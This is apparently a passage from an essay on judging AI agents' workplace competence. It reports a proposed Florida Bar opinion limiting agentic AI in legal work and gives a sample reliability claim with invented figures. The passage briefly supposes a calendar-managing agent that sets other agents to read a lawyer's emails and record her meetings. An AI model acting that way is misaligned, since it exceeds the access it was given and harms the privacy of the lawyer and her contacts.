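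Some professions may also rule out certain tasks however well a system does them. Robert (2026), in *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines*, reports on a draft opinion that says AI agents should never take depositions, negotiate claims or do anything that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. A bar committee was due to vote on the draft in the week after the article appeared on 3 December, with a final vote likely in the spring. The draft also warns about tasks that sound harmless, such as managing a lawyer's calendar, because the agent could set other agents to read her emails and record her meetings, and each of those tasks carries its own legal risks. If the bar adopts the opinion, Florida lawyers will have to check whether they may delegate a task before considering whether it would save them time.

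### Rewriting the claim

"Our agent is intern-level" leaves out nearly everything a manager needs. An employer who had tested an agent on the repeated experiments could write something like this instead, with invented figures:

In November 2026, our agent (model version 3.2, with access to our code and computing cluster) was about as reliable as interns in their second month at repeating a finished experiment on a smaller model. We tested it on 20 experiments from the previous quarter, all with complete code and data. It tried each one three times, with no help after the written brief, and got 51 of 60 tries right, including all three tries on 15 of the experiments. Four interns did five experiments each with the same brief, tools and time limit, and got 14 of 20 right. That sample is too small to show that the agent is better. A 30-minute check caught eight of the agent's nine failures.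 We haven't tested the agent on incomplete data or on designing experiments. We will repeat the test when the model or its tools change.
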